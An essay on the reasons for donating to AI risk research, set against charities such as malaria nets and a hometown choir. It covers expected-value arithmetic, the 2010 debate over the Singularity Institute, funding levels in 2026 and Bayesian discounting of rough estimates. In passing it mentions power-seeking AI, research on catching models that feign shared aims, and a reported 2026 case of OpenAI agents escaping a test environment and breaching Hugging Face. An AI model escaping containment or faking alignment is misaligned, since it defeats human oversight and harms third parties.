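# Expected value, personal interest and sentiment as reasons for donating to AI risk research

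## What a donor is asked to justify

AI risk research aims to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Most of it is either technical safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or policy research on how governments and companies should handle such systems. Private donors have funded this work since the 2000s. Some defend their gifts by calculating that the money does more expected good there than anywhere else. Others say that the subject moves, frightens or fascinates them. Philosophers, charity evaluators and donors still disagree about which kind of reason can justify a gift.

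Suppose a donor with $1,000 is choosing between an AI safety group, a charity that hands out mosquito nets against malaria, and the choir in her home town where she learned to sing. If she decides by calculating how much good each gift would probably do, she quickly rules out the choir. The malaria charity has a record she can check. The AI group has no such record, but everyone alive benefits if it succeeds. If she decides by attachment, the choir is the obvious choice, but she could also feel drawn to either of the others. She may have lost a relative to malaria, lain awake worrying about AI, or found its puzzles more absorbing than anything else she reads about. Two donors can therefore give the same amount to the same AI group and disagree completely about what makes it a good gift.

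### Expected value and the next thousand dollars

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1,000 gift to a malaria charity has a one-in-five chance of saving a life, while the same gift to an AI risk research group has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. If either gift fails, it achieves nothing, so that outcome adds zero to the sum.

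- Malaria charity: 1/5 × 1 life = 0.2 lives
- AI group: 1/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 lives = 8 lives

A gift to the AI group has forty times the expected value of a gift to the malaria charity, but this result depends on a probability of one in a billion, which the donor cannot observe. At one in 40 billion the two gifts are equal, and at one in 100 billion the malaria charity is ahead. Nobody could use experience to distinguish between these probabilities.

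The calculation also has to estimate what her $1,000 would add to what others already give, not how much good the charity does as a whole. A donation judged this way is called a marginal donation. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, once explained the idea with a food bank that collects food that shops and restaurants would throw away. If the food bank is short of leftover food rather than money, another $100,000 may feed hardly anyone extra, however much good the food bank already does.

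### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

A justifying reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved the person to act. A motivating reason is what actually moved the person. If someone buys mosquito nets because a colleague asked him to, the request is his motivating reason. The lives the nets may save are a justifying reason for the gift, even if he never thought about them.

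A donation that looks sentimental can rest on a claim about its effects, and that claim could be true or false. A commenter on GiveWell's food bank post always gave at least a token sum when friends asked, even to charities the commenter thought were poor choices, to encourage the friends to keep giving.

Arguments about donating to AI risk research often confuse three questions. The first is why people give, which is a psychological question that surveys and experiments can help answer. The second is whether it is acceptable to give for that reason, which is an ethical question. A donor can truthfully report that she gave out of fear and still wonder whether fear is a good enough reason when the same money would buy malaria nets. The third is whether her reason should persuade anyone else. Someone who loves the choir she sang in may well be entitled to support it for that reason, but her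 love for it doesn't give a stranger a reason to donate.

In an early piece, *Too much attention on the giver's experience; not enough on the recipient's*, GiveWell complained that charities tell donors great stories while hardly anyone examines what the charities achieve. GiveWell granted that how giving benefits the giver matters too. Its complaint was about what ought to guide gifts, so a survey showing that donors enjoy the stories could not refute it.

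### What the research is, and why its payoff is hard to measure

The case for worrying about AI rests on arguments about systems that do not yet exist or are only now appearing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review two influential ones. One, the problem of power-seeking, is that advanced AI systems may, under certain assumptions, seek power as a means to whatever goals they have, and that they may get it, which could end in catastrophe. Some researchers try to make models truthful, reliable and faithful to human intent. Others, such as the laboratory Redwood Research, study how to keep a model in check even if it can't be trusted, and how to catch a model that only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Policy researchers work on testing, law and international agreements.

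A malaria researcher can compare villages that have nets with villages that do not, and repeat the comparison the next year. No such comparison is possible for Redwood's work, because advanced AI will arrive only once and everyone will share the outcome. If no catastrophe comes, a donor will not be able to tell whether the research prevented it or the danger was always small.

A donor can see more immediate results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outside researchers, including Redwood's chief scientist, investigate on its premises for six days, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) recounts. That work was a product of charitable money, but how far it lowered the chance of a catastrophe is still a matter of judgement.

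AI safety research can also do harm. A failed project might leave everyone worse off, for instance by giving developers the confidence to build something they otherwise wouldn't have, whereas a bed net that fails leaves a family roughly where it was. So a donor has to estimate whether a project will help or harm, as well as by how much.

### The dispute of 2010

These difficulties became public through the case of one small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The Institute wanted the first machines to surpass human intelligence to be "friendly", meaning that their goals would fit human values. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote much of the early material on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, and a number of the forum's users gave to the Institute. Some of them also read GiveWell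 and asked for its opinion of the Institute.

Karnofsky gave a first answer in March 2010, in the comments on the food bank post. He listed six questions for any organisation that works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He thought the Institute had strong answers about what the danger was, whether this was the time to address it, and who else was doing so. He was not satisfied with its answers about what it would do and how outsiders could track its progress, what more money would change, and whether its staff had the skills to outdo rival organisations.

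The fuller argument took place that summer in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post in which Karnofsky accepted that AI carried enormous risks but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Paul Crowley, a commenter, argued from expected value. He asked how, for anyone who cares about total welfare, even the best charity for people alive today could match one that slightly reduced existential risk. Robert Daoust replied that he preferred present benefits because they are actual, while risks are only risks. Ian Turner asked what would follow if the charity ended life while trying to reduce the risk. Crowley answered that a donor need only believe that the gift lowers the risk on average by a non-negligible amount, and need not be confident of success.

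Karnofsky agreed with the literal meaning of Crowley's statement but said that little followed from it. He had not yet heard a proposal that he believed would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works do. It bothered him that the arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. He added that projects with visible results in the short or medium term face more checks against reality and are more likely to succeed.

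Nick Beckstead answered by comparing donating to voting. A single vote in some swing states has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting there is not foolish. He found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could cut existential risk by one in a billion. He admitted that the comparison is weakened because donors to existential risk charities, unlike voters, cannot count on millions of others to take part. Karnofsky replied that he objected to unsupported probabilities, not small ones. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure for the Institute's chance of success, only a sense that it was very unlikely. He later developed this objection into a statistical argument against taking such estimates literally.

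In August 2010 a LessWrong user called XiXiDu, who was already a donor, asked in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* what data supported the probabilities that the Institute's supporters gave. XiXiDu called their reasoning a castle in the air, internally coherent but based on nothing that a third party had examined, and wondered why better-known thinkers about the future were not giving the Institute all they had. The post drew more than 500 comments.

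A supporter called Rain replied with a list of reasons that began "I want what they're selling" and mixed the two kinds of defence. Rain wanted something wiser than any human that could explain the universe and end death and pain. Rain also believed that utility calculations overwhelmingly favoured the longest view, liked the company of people who thought about the same things, and expected the Institute to fail. When pressed on some of these reasons, Rain said that not all of them were purely rational, and when XiXiDu remained unpersuaded, Rain suggested reading the original material. Rain had explained fully and honestly why Rain gave, but did not offer this as a reason for others to give. XiXiDu, who had written the critique, answered the opening wish with "that's why I'm donating as well", and so already had a motivating reason and was asking for a justifying one.

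Yudkowsky's much stricter reply was that a donor should discount each charity's expected benefit by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the one with the highest marginal expected utility per dollar, unless the gift is so large that further dollars start to do less. He counted charitable spending that merely makes the donor feel good as selfish, although he allowed that this feeling affects how much people give. XiXiDu's difficulty in judging the claims should itself affect the probability. This is a clear rule for using a probability, but it does not supply the probability XiXiDu had asked for.

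The critics also disagreed that the gift was at worst a waste. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Jonah S., who also took part in the GiveWell exchange, argued that donations to the Institute had negative expected impact because its staff made claims that put people off the subject. Rain, on the other side of the debate, thought that a donation to the Institute somewhat advanced dangerous AI but advanced friendly AI more.

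When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Institute the following February, the Institute's representatives said that it was still laying the groundwork and that a full project, once it had the right team, could cost several million dollars a year. GiveWell understood that the Institute was not yet seeking new donors, and wanted to know whether existing donors should keep giving. So even if every claim about the danger was true, another $1,000 might have changed very little that year.

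Karnofsky later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had found AI risk "fascinating and fun to discuss" since 2007 but had not treated that as a reason to fund it. He had assumed that experts ignored the Institute because they had strong arguments against it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014, Karnofsky watched for those arguments and heard none that convinced him. By early 2015 he thought the risk was real.

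### Who pays for the field in 2026

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky helped build out of GiveWell, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and is now by far the largest funder of AI risk research. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and training and supporting people in the field. It is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims people intend. Most of its money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors across all its causes.

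The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, is the main new funder. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), promised at least $1 billion within a year, but that sum also covers medicine, jobs and community programmes. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), said the foundation was preparing more than $130 million in grants under its AI programme. The safety of AI models is one of that programme's four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

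The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online funding platform Manifund keeps up to date, gives the widest view, though many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who can give through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | donors of over $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | nobody outside |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | donors of over $100,000, for its private funds |
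| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | nobody outside |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100m | donors who meet its gift policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | no stated policy |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | donors who might give $50,000 or more |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | anyone, no stated minimum |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | anyone, no stated minimum |

The table's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund adds together two Coefficient funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Including four smaller funders not in the table, Manifund's estimates total about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give to others. Grantmakers expect much more money from people who own shares in AI companies and therefore have a conflict of interest.

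In 2010 Rain, who claimed to be no more than upper middle class, covered over 3 percent of the Singularity Institute's running costs for the year. Today $1,000 is about a millionth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. A donation that size can still do a lot if it goes where the large funders do not. Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, is not short of money. It names staff time as the main limit on its work, and it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Some small projects may therefore lack money only because no grantmaker has had time to look at them, and a donor who can judge such a project might achieve far more than her share of the total suggests. Without that ability, she may add little to what the large funders already provide.

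## Giving where the expected value is highest

To work out what $1,000 adds to AI risk research, a donor can estimate the effect of a much larger sum and scale it down proportionally. She multiplies the probability of a catastrophe, the share of that probability that the larger sum would remove, and the number of lives at stake to get the expected number of lives saved. She then adjusts the result for what would happen if she kept her money.

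### From a billion dollars to the price of one life

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people. Many experts would not find that outlandish. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Suppose also that $1 billion of well-chosen research would reduce the risk by a hundredth, from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, or 0.1 percentage points.

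- Lives saved in expectation: 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000
- Cost per life: $1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $125

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of about $5,500 per life saved for GiveWell's 2022–2024 funding of the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies mosquito nets. So in this example, AI risk research saves 44 lives for the cost of saving one with nets.

Most of the doubt is about whether $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. If it removed only a ten-thousandth, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 0.001 percentage points, each life saved would cost $12,500, and nets would save more than twice as many lives per dollar. The two would be equally cost-effective if $1 billion lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0023 percentage points. A donor can learn from surveys what researchers think about the size of the risk, but she has little to go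 on in estimating how much of it a billion dollars would remove, except her own judgement and that of people who want the money.

Supporters of the calculation reply that research can be very inefficient and still have the higher expected value. A programme as expensive as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, would save lives at $325 each if it lowered the risk by one percentage point. At GiveWell's cost per life saved with nets, the same reduction would be worth up to $440 billion. A donor who thinks the research mostly fails can accept this argument, because it only requires occasional success.

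The estimate also assumes that nobody else would have funded the project. Suppose her $1,000 goes to a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. The project gets the same amount either way, but Coefficient has $1,000 left over, so the effect of her gift is whatever Coefficient does with that money. If it makes another safety grant that is half as effective, her cost per life doubles from $125 to $250. Because Coefficient's staff are already stretched, the $1,000 may also sit unspent for a long time, which would delay any effect of her gift.

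### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made an early public estimate of this kind in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who covered the talk live and found it rather silly, recorded her starting figures as a 7 percent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected. On one slide, she estimated that $100 of funding, or half a day's work, would save around 800 lives. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said that the bargain seemed robust, and that if advanced AI arrived gradually, it would be perhaps ten times worse but still extraordinarily good.

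Soon afterwards a donor on LessWrong asked why $1,000 should go to the Institute and not to the SENS Foundation, which funds research against ageing. Salamon answered that, as a very crude guess, the Institute saved eight people alive today per dollar, and many more if one counted future people. She said an extra $1,000 would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's time, and that the Institute had a backlog of academic papers and other projects. Together, her claims implied that nearly a month of work on those projects would save about 8,000 people alive today.

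Eight lives per dollar is a thousand times better than the $125 example. One LessWrong commenter converted it to a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction for each dollar, or roughly a one-in-2,000 chance from doubling the Institute's budget for a year, and thought this didn't sound obviously crazy. A 7 percent risk to 7 billion people is 490 million expected deaths, so at a steady eight lives per dollar, $61 million would have removed the danger. Funders have since spent many times that, so the rate could only have applied to the first dollars in a field that had almost no funding.

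In 2013 Alexander Kruel, who had questioned the Institute's claims in 2010 under the name XiXiDu, published the figure as a claim about donations to the Institute. Some of its supporters objected that the figure in the talk was for progress towards a good outcome in general, and that the Institute worked on only one route to it. That may be a fair reading of the slide, but Salamon had applied the same number to the Institute itself in her answer to the LessWrong donor. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute by then, complained that Kruel had left out Salamon's warnings, and added that he definitely disagreed with her about robustness. Salamon agreed with Muehlhauser. She said that the issue looked more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she now thought a donation achieved less, though still a lot. She would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

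### Counting people who are not yet born

Salamon's figure of eight lives counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and a donor who counts those people gets very different numbers. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the best-known version of this argument, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) claim that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today, including how to spend money to do good.

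They write that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 percent, but they assume only 0.1 percent over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove 1 percent of that risk. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points per billion dollars, the same as in the pessimistic case from the example above. The rest of the estimate depends on how many people will live in the future, for which they use three figures.

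| Expected future lives | What would produce that number | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | Ten billion people a century, on Earth only, for a million years | 100 |
| A billion billion (10¹⁸) | A one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system | 1 million |
| A trillion trillion (10²⁴) | Small chances of far larger populations, including digital minds | 1 trillion |

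They estimate that bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100, using GiveWell's older figure of about $4,000 per life. Even in the first row, where humanity never leaves Earth, AI risk research therefore saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar in expectation. The third row's estimate is so large because it counts small chances of enormous populations, and some philosophers reject that kind of reasoning as fanaticism.

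Without future people, the same assumptions yield 0.008 lives saved per $100, or $12,500 per life, and nets save about three times as many lives per dollar. So on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the case for AI research over nets depends on future generations. But they also mention two surveys with a median risk of 5 percent. If 5 percent replaces 0.1 percent and the other assumptions stay the same, the cost falls to $250 per present life. A donor who cares only about people alive today could still choose AI risk research over nets if she accepts the surveys and the assumed 1 percent reduction in risk.

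Greaves and MacAskill made the same calculation for other dangers, and their estimates were lower for those with better data. They based their estimate for finding the remaining large asteroids on the known frequency of impacts and the cost of telescopes. On the smallest of their three futures, the search saves 0.00003 lives per $100, far fewer than nets. Preparing health systems for pandemics saves 0.02, slightly fewer than nets. AI work saves 100, but they concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence to guide that estimate. It could still be right, since a danger can be both large and hard to measure, but it is the highest because of two guesses, that the risk is at least one in a thousand and that a billion dollars removes a hundredth of it.

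The second guess is also out of date. Greaves and MacAskill relied on how neglected the subject was. At the time, the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus spent under $30 million a year on them, and the philosophers said they weren't sure their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent heavily on the far future. Manifund estimates that funders will give nearly twice the philosophers' hypothetical billion in 2026 alone. If the best projects got money first, the next billion will reduce the risk less than the first did. But researchers can now experiment on the kind of system they worry about, which may make each dollar reduce the risk more. Nobody has measured either effect.

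A donor who leaves out future generations also has to compare AI risk research with causes other than nets, such as preventing nuclear war. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes a 40 percent chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years, 5 billion deaths if it comes, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1 percent of the risk. That spending would save 20 million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, so extinction is far worse if future people count. But this donor considers 5 billion deaths five-eighths as bad as the 8 billion in an extinction, so she has to compare the two causes by the cost of saving a life.

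### What a country should pay and what a donor should pay

Jones recommends heavy spending even though his main calculation leaves out future generations. American agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. In his model, people choose how much to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives in about a decade. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year was worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tried. The main exceptions combined a low risk with research that did little to reduce it.

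Meeting the agencies' standard doesn't add to the case for donating, because a programme can meet it and still save far fewer lives per dollar than other options. One that saved lives for $1 million each would be a bargain by that standard, but it would cost about 180 times as much per life saved as nets.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the GDP is America's, about $29 trillion, and all 8 billion people benefit, that reduction of a quarter of a percentage point saves 20 million lives in expectation, at an average of about $1.45 million each. His formula makes the first dollars more productive than the average, but only by a factor of 1.4. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, applied to the same 8 billion people, gave $12,500 per life. Jones's average is more than 100 times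 higher, even though he assumes ten times as much risk, because he assumes that money reduces the risk far less effectively. A donor could accept everything Jones says about the national budget and still have reason to give to bed nets instead.

### When a gift has to tip the balance

All of these estimates assume that each dollar reduces the risk by about the same small amount. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning about where to give, built a model in 2024 that instead assumes solving the alignment problem costs some unknown amount. In this model, a donation matters only if it carries total spending past that amount before dangerous AI arrives, much as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. Otherwise, the problem either stays unsolved despite the donation or would have been solved without it.

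Dickens's median guess was that alignment would cost perhaps $100 billion to solve and that the world would spend $1 billion. All of a donation's expected value comes from the chance that total spending lands close to the cost, where a gift could tip the balance. Dickens was unsure enough about both figures for that chance to be real. The problem might turn out to be easy and cost less than a billion, or spending might grow a hundredfold. If his uncertainty about each figure had followed a normal bell curve, the chance would have been too small to matter, because bell curves have very thin tails and the two would hardly have overlapped.

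The result depends heavily on how wide the uncertainty is. The table below uses made-up spreads to illustrate this, but keeps Dickens's median guesses, which put the price of solving the problem most likely at around 100 times what the world spends. The uncertainty is on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The table assumes that all 8 billion people die if the problem stays unsolved. The last column shows the cost per life saved by an extra $10 million.

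| Price as a multiple of spending (two-thirds likely to lie in this range) | Chance that spending suffices | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 2.3% | about $5 |
| 32 to 316 | 0.003% | about $1,100 |
| 46 to 215 | one in a billion | about $16 million |

All three rows have the same best guess. The donor's confidence in that guess determines whether the gift looks wonderful or useless, and the less confident she is, the better it looks. This is correct as probability theory, but it is awkward in practice because people are bad at judging how unsure they are. Few could say with conviction whether they belong in the first row or the second.

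Dickens used his model to compare technical research with policy work, by which he mainly meant advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI. With his inputs, which he called made up, a dollar for policy did about three times as much good as a dollar for research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above a thousand. The ratio fell below one if the world had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government action, because an extra research dollar is most likely to change the outcome when the odds are about even. Dickens had chosen policy before he built the model. Still, his model shows that a donor can be fully convinced of the danger and conclude from an expected value calculation that she should not fund technical research.

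The model also implies that an extra dollar can do more as other people give more, because a larger total is closer to the price. Funders normally expect each extra dollar to do less as a field fills up. Suppose the world ends up spending $2 billion instead of $1 billion, while the price stays the same. The next dollar becomes slightly less valuable in the first row of the table, but more than four times as valuable in the second. Dickens's guess of $1 billion may well prove too low, since Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about $2.4 billion, including policy work and double counting. Whether the new money makes a small donor more or less useful depends on whether safety is all-or-nothing, as the model assumes, or comes by degrees. In practice, partial progress might still help, for instance by making some catastrophes less likely or giving people time to react to a warning.

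The same kind of model works better for elections. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens examined another donor's estimate of the value of giving to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The estimate depended on the chance that the primary would be close, the number of votes that would swing a close race, and the cost of winning a vote through advertising. Past elections provide evidence on all three inputs, but there is no earlier alignment problem from which to estimate the cost of solving one.

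In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens kept mostly the same priorities. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent and thought policy and advocacy were still much more neglected than technical research. He now wanted his donations to make a global ban on superintelligent AI more likely, one that would last until someone proves it safe. He didn't expect this to work, but called it the least bad plan he had heard of.

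He also compared AI safety with work on AI and animals. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an AI which does what humans want will also be good for animals. That leaves a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome for them, yet work on AI and animals gets far less than 20 percent as much money as AI safety does. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to what a cause already receives, a donation does more good in the animal work. Under this rule, other people's donations to a cause are a reason to give elsewhere, whereas under his 2024 model they could be a reason to give to the same cause. Dickens took the argument seriously but kept his own donations on catastrophic risk, because the kind of advocacy he favoured was also very short of money, and because a pause in AI development would gain time for the animals too.

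### Why the whole gift should go to one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in the online magazine Slate in 1997 that a donor with a modest sum should give all of it to the charity she ranks highest. Many people dislike this conclusion, but it follows from the calculating view with very little mathematics. Yudkowsky later gave XiXiDu the same rule.

Call the total good done by two charities G(x, y), where x and y are their budgets. A donor adds a dollars to the first and b dollars to the second, and her gift is tiny compared with either budget. The extra good is then very nearly

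a × G₁ + b × G₂,

where G₁ and G₂ are the amounts of good that one more dollar does at each charity. She has a fixed sum to divide, so every dollar she moves from the lower figure to the higher one is an improvement, right up to the last. Suppose that one charity saves a life for $5,000 and another for $6,000. Giving $1,000 to the first saves 0.2 lives in expectation. Splitting the money equally saves 0.183.

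The first $500 of a $1,000 gift doesn't use up the best opportunities of a charity with a $100 million budget. Dividing the money would make sense if it did. If the better charity's cost per life rises in proportion to its budget, the whole gift raises that cost from $5,000 to $5,000.05, still well below the other charity's $6,000. Landsburg made fun of donors who give to heart research and then to cancer research, as if their first gift had largely solved heart disease.

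The expected value view rejects the common analogy between splitting donations and diversifying investments. An investor diversifies to protect herself, because losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would please her. But the tenth person a charity saves benefits as much as the first, whether or not the donor's other gifts work out. Uncertainty about the charities doesn't change the result, because expected value already takes it into account. A donor who can't tell whether an AI safety group or a bed net charity is better should, on this view, give everything to the one she expects to do more good per dollar, even if the difference is slight. Some philosophers think she may reasonably prefer a safer mixture, but they have to reject part of the expected value view to say so.

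The argument has exceptions. Coefficient Giving is large enough to exhaust a charity's best opportunities, so it has to spread its money. Thousands of small donors who follow the same recommendation can together have the same effect, so each should consider what the whole group does. Charities also change, and this year's best choice may have all the money it needs next year. For AI risk research, the most important exception is small projects. If a researcher needs $600 to finish an experiment, the next $400 may achieve nothing there, and a donor with $1,000 should give the rest elsewhere. Dickens's own giving fits this exception at least partly. He gave mainly to one protest group in 2024, but he also gave $10,000 to an organisation that tests messages about AI risk, because he expected it to run many tests for little money.

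Outside these cases, a donor who splits her gift is probably after something besides the most expected good. By Landsburg's reasoning, it must be something that a few hundred dollars can largely satisfy, so that the next few hundred are better spent on something else. Her wish to have done her part is often like this, whereas a few hundred dollars barely reduces the amount of suffering in the world. In one LessWrong discussion of the argument, a commenter said he gave because it felt good, so he would give to one cause until that wish was satisfied and then turn to another. Robin Hanson, another economist, reportedly berated people at an effective altruism summit for supporting several charities. According to one account of his criticism, the habit comes from scope insensitivity, since one cause feels like one good deed however many people it helps.

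The donor who wrote to Salamon had given about six times as much to the SENS Foundation as to the Singularity Institute, and asked how he should divide his donations. By Landsburg's argument, he should have given everything to one of them. His reasons suggest why he hadn't. He thought that friendly AI would bring the greater benefit, that research on ageing was more likely to succeed first, and that its success would help keep him alive until the AI arrived. The last reason is understandable, but it has little to do with which charity does more good for everyone else. Salamon suggested that he estimate the value of SENS in the same way and mentioned a third organisation he might consider, but she didn't tell him to choose just one.

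Giving everything to one charity also makes the decision very sensitive to the estimate behind it. Suppose a donor counts only living people and is choosing between nets at $5,500 per life and AI risk research. All her money should go to nets if she believes that $1 billion of research lowers the risk by 0.0022 percentage points, but to research if she believes it lowers the risk by 0.0024 points.

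## Discounting estimates that rest on guesses

A donor whose whole gift depends on the difference between 0.0022 and 0.0024 percentage points might well wonder how far to trust either figure. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that a donor should not take a rough estimate at face value, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

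### Three reviews against two hundred

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants on the review site Yelp. A new one has three reviews that average 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, because three happy customers are weak evidence and few restaurants are perfect. Someone who ranked them by average score would pick the new one.

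BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, solves this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70. But the choice of ten is a judgement call. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when it lowered the number.

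In another of Karnofsky's examples, a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but he makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he takes the guess literally, he lets the child drown. One commenter replied that nobody should put much confidence in a wild guess, so a man who calculated properly would save the child. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity adviser Giving What We Can, made the same point more generally in the comments at GiveWell (2011). He thought Karnofsky had confused the sound aim of maximising expected value with a careless way of calculating it. Karnofsky accepted the aim but was criticising donors who multiply a few guesses together and treat the result as the expected value.

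### Averaging the estimate with what one already believed

What someone believed about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it is called a prior. Suppose a donor's prior for the good a gift does, t, is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. She then sees an estimate x, which equals t plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation e. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes her new probability for each value of t proportional to

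exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − t)² / 2e²).

The first factor is her prior, and the second is how likely she was to see this estimate if t is the true value. Collecting the terms in t produces another bell curve, with mean

(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell.

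Karnofsky measured good on a scale where 0 is an average charity and 1 is a charity one standard deviation better. If a donor's estimate is x and its error is e, she should expect x/(1 + e²). For an estimate of 10, she should expect 9.9 if the error is 0.1 and 5 if the error is 1. If the error is 10, she should expect only about 0.1, which is barely better than average.

He then supposed that the error, e, is always as large as the estimate, X, reasoning that a back-of-the-envelope calculation can easily turn out to be worthless, however large its result. The donor should then expect X/(X² + 1). This is highest when X is 1, so above 1, a larger estimate should raise her expectation less.

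Some donors try to be careful by cutting every rough estimate by a fixed fraction, for instance by assuming a 99 percent chance that it is worthless. The table compares this with Karnofsky's adjustment.

| Estimate | After a fixed 99 percent cut | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

A large enough claimed payoff will always outweigh a fixed discount, even a severe one. Karnofsky therefore offered his adjustment as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an expected-value calculation.

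The discount is smaller when several independent estimates agree. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), Karnofsky considered independent estimates that all give the same figure X, each with an error of X. The most a donor can expect rises from 0.5 with one estimate to 1 with four and 2 with sixteen. He concluded that when information is poor, a donor learns more by checking a charity's story from many angles than by refining one calculation. This only works if the estimates are independent, so ten calculations of the value of AI risk research don't count as ten pieces of evidence if they all use the same guess about how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove.

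### Repeating the exercise in factors of ten

Estimates of the cost of saving a life through AI risk research range from Salamon's 13 cents to the $1.45 million implied by Jones's baseline. When figures differ by such large factors, a bell curve describes them poorly on an ordinary scale and better on a logarithmic one.

Suppose a donor's prior is centred on a typical charity, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). She reads an estimate that an AI safety group does 1,000 times as much good per dollar, which is three orders of magnitude more. If the estimate's standard error is also one order of magnitude, the prior and the estimate get equal weight, and her adjusted figure is one and a half orders, or about 32 times. If the standard error is two orders, the estimate gets only a fifth of the weight, and the adjusted figure is about 4 times.

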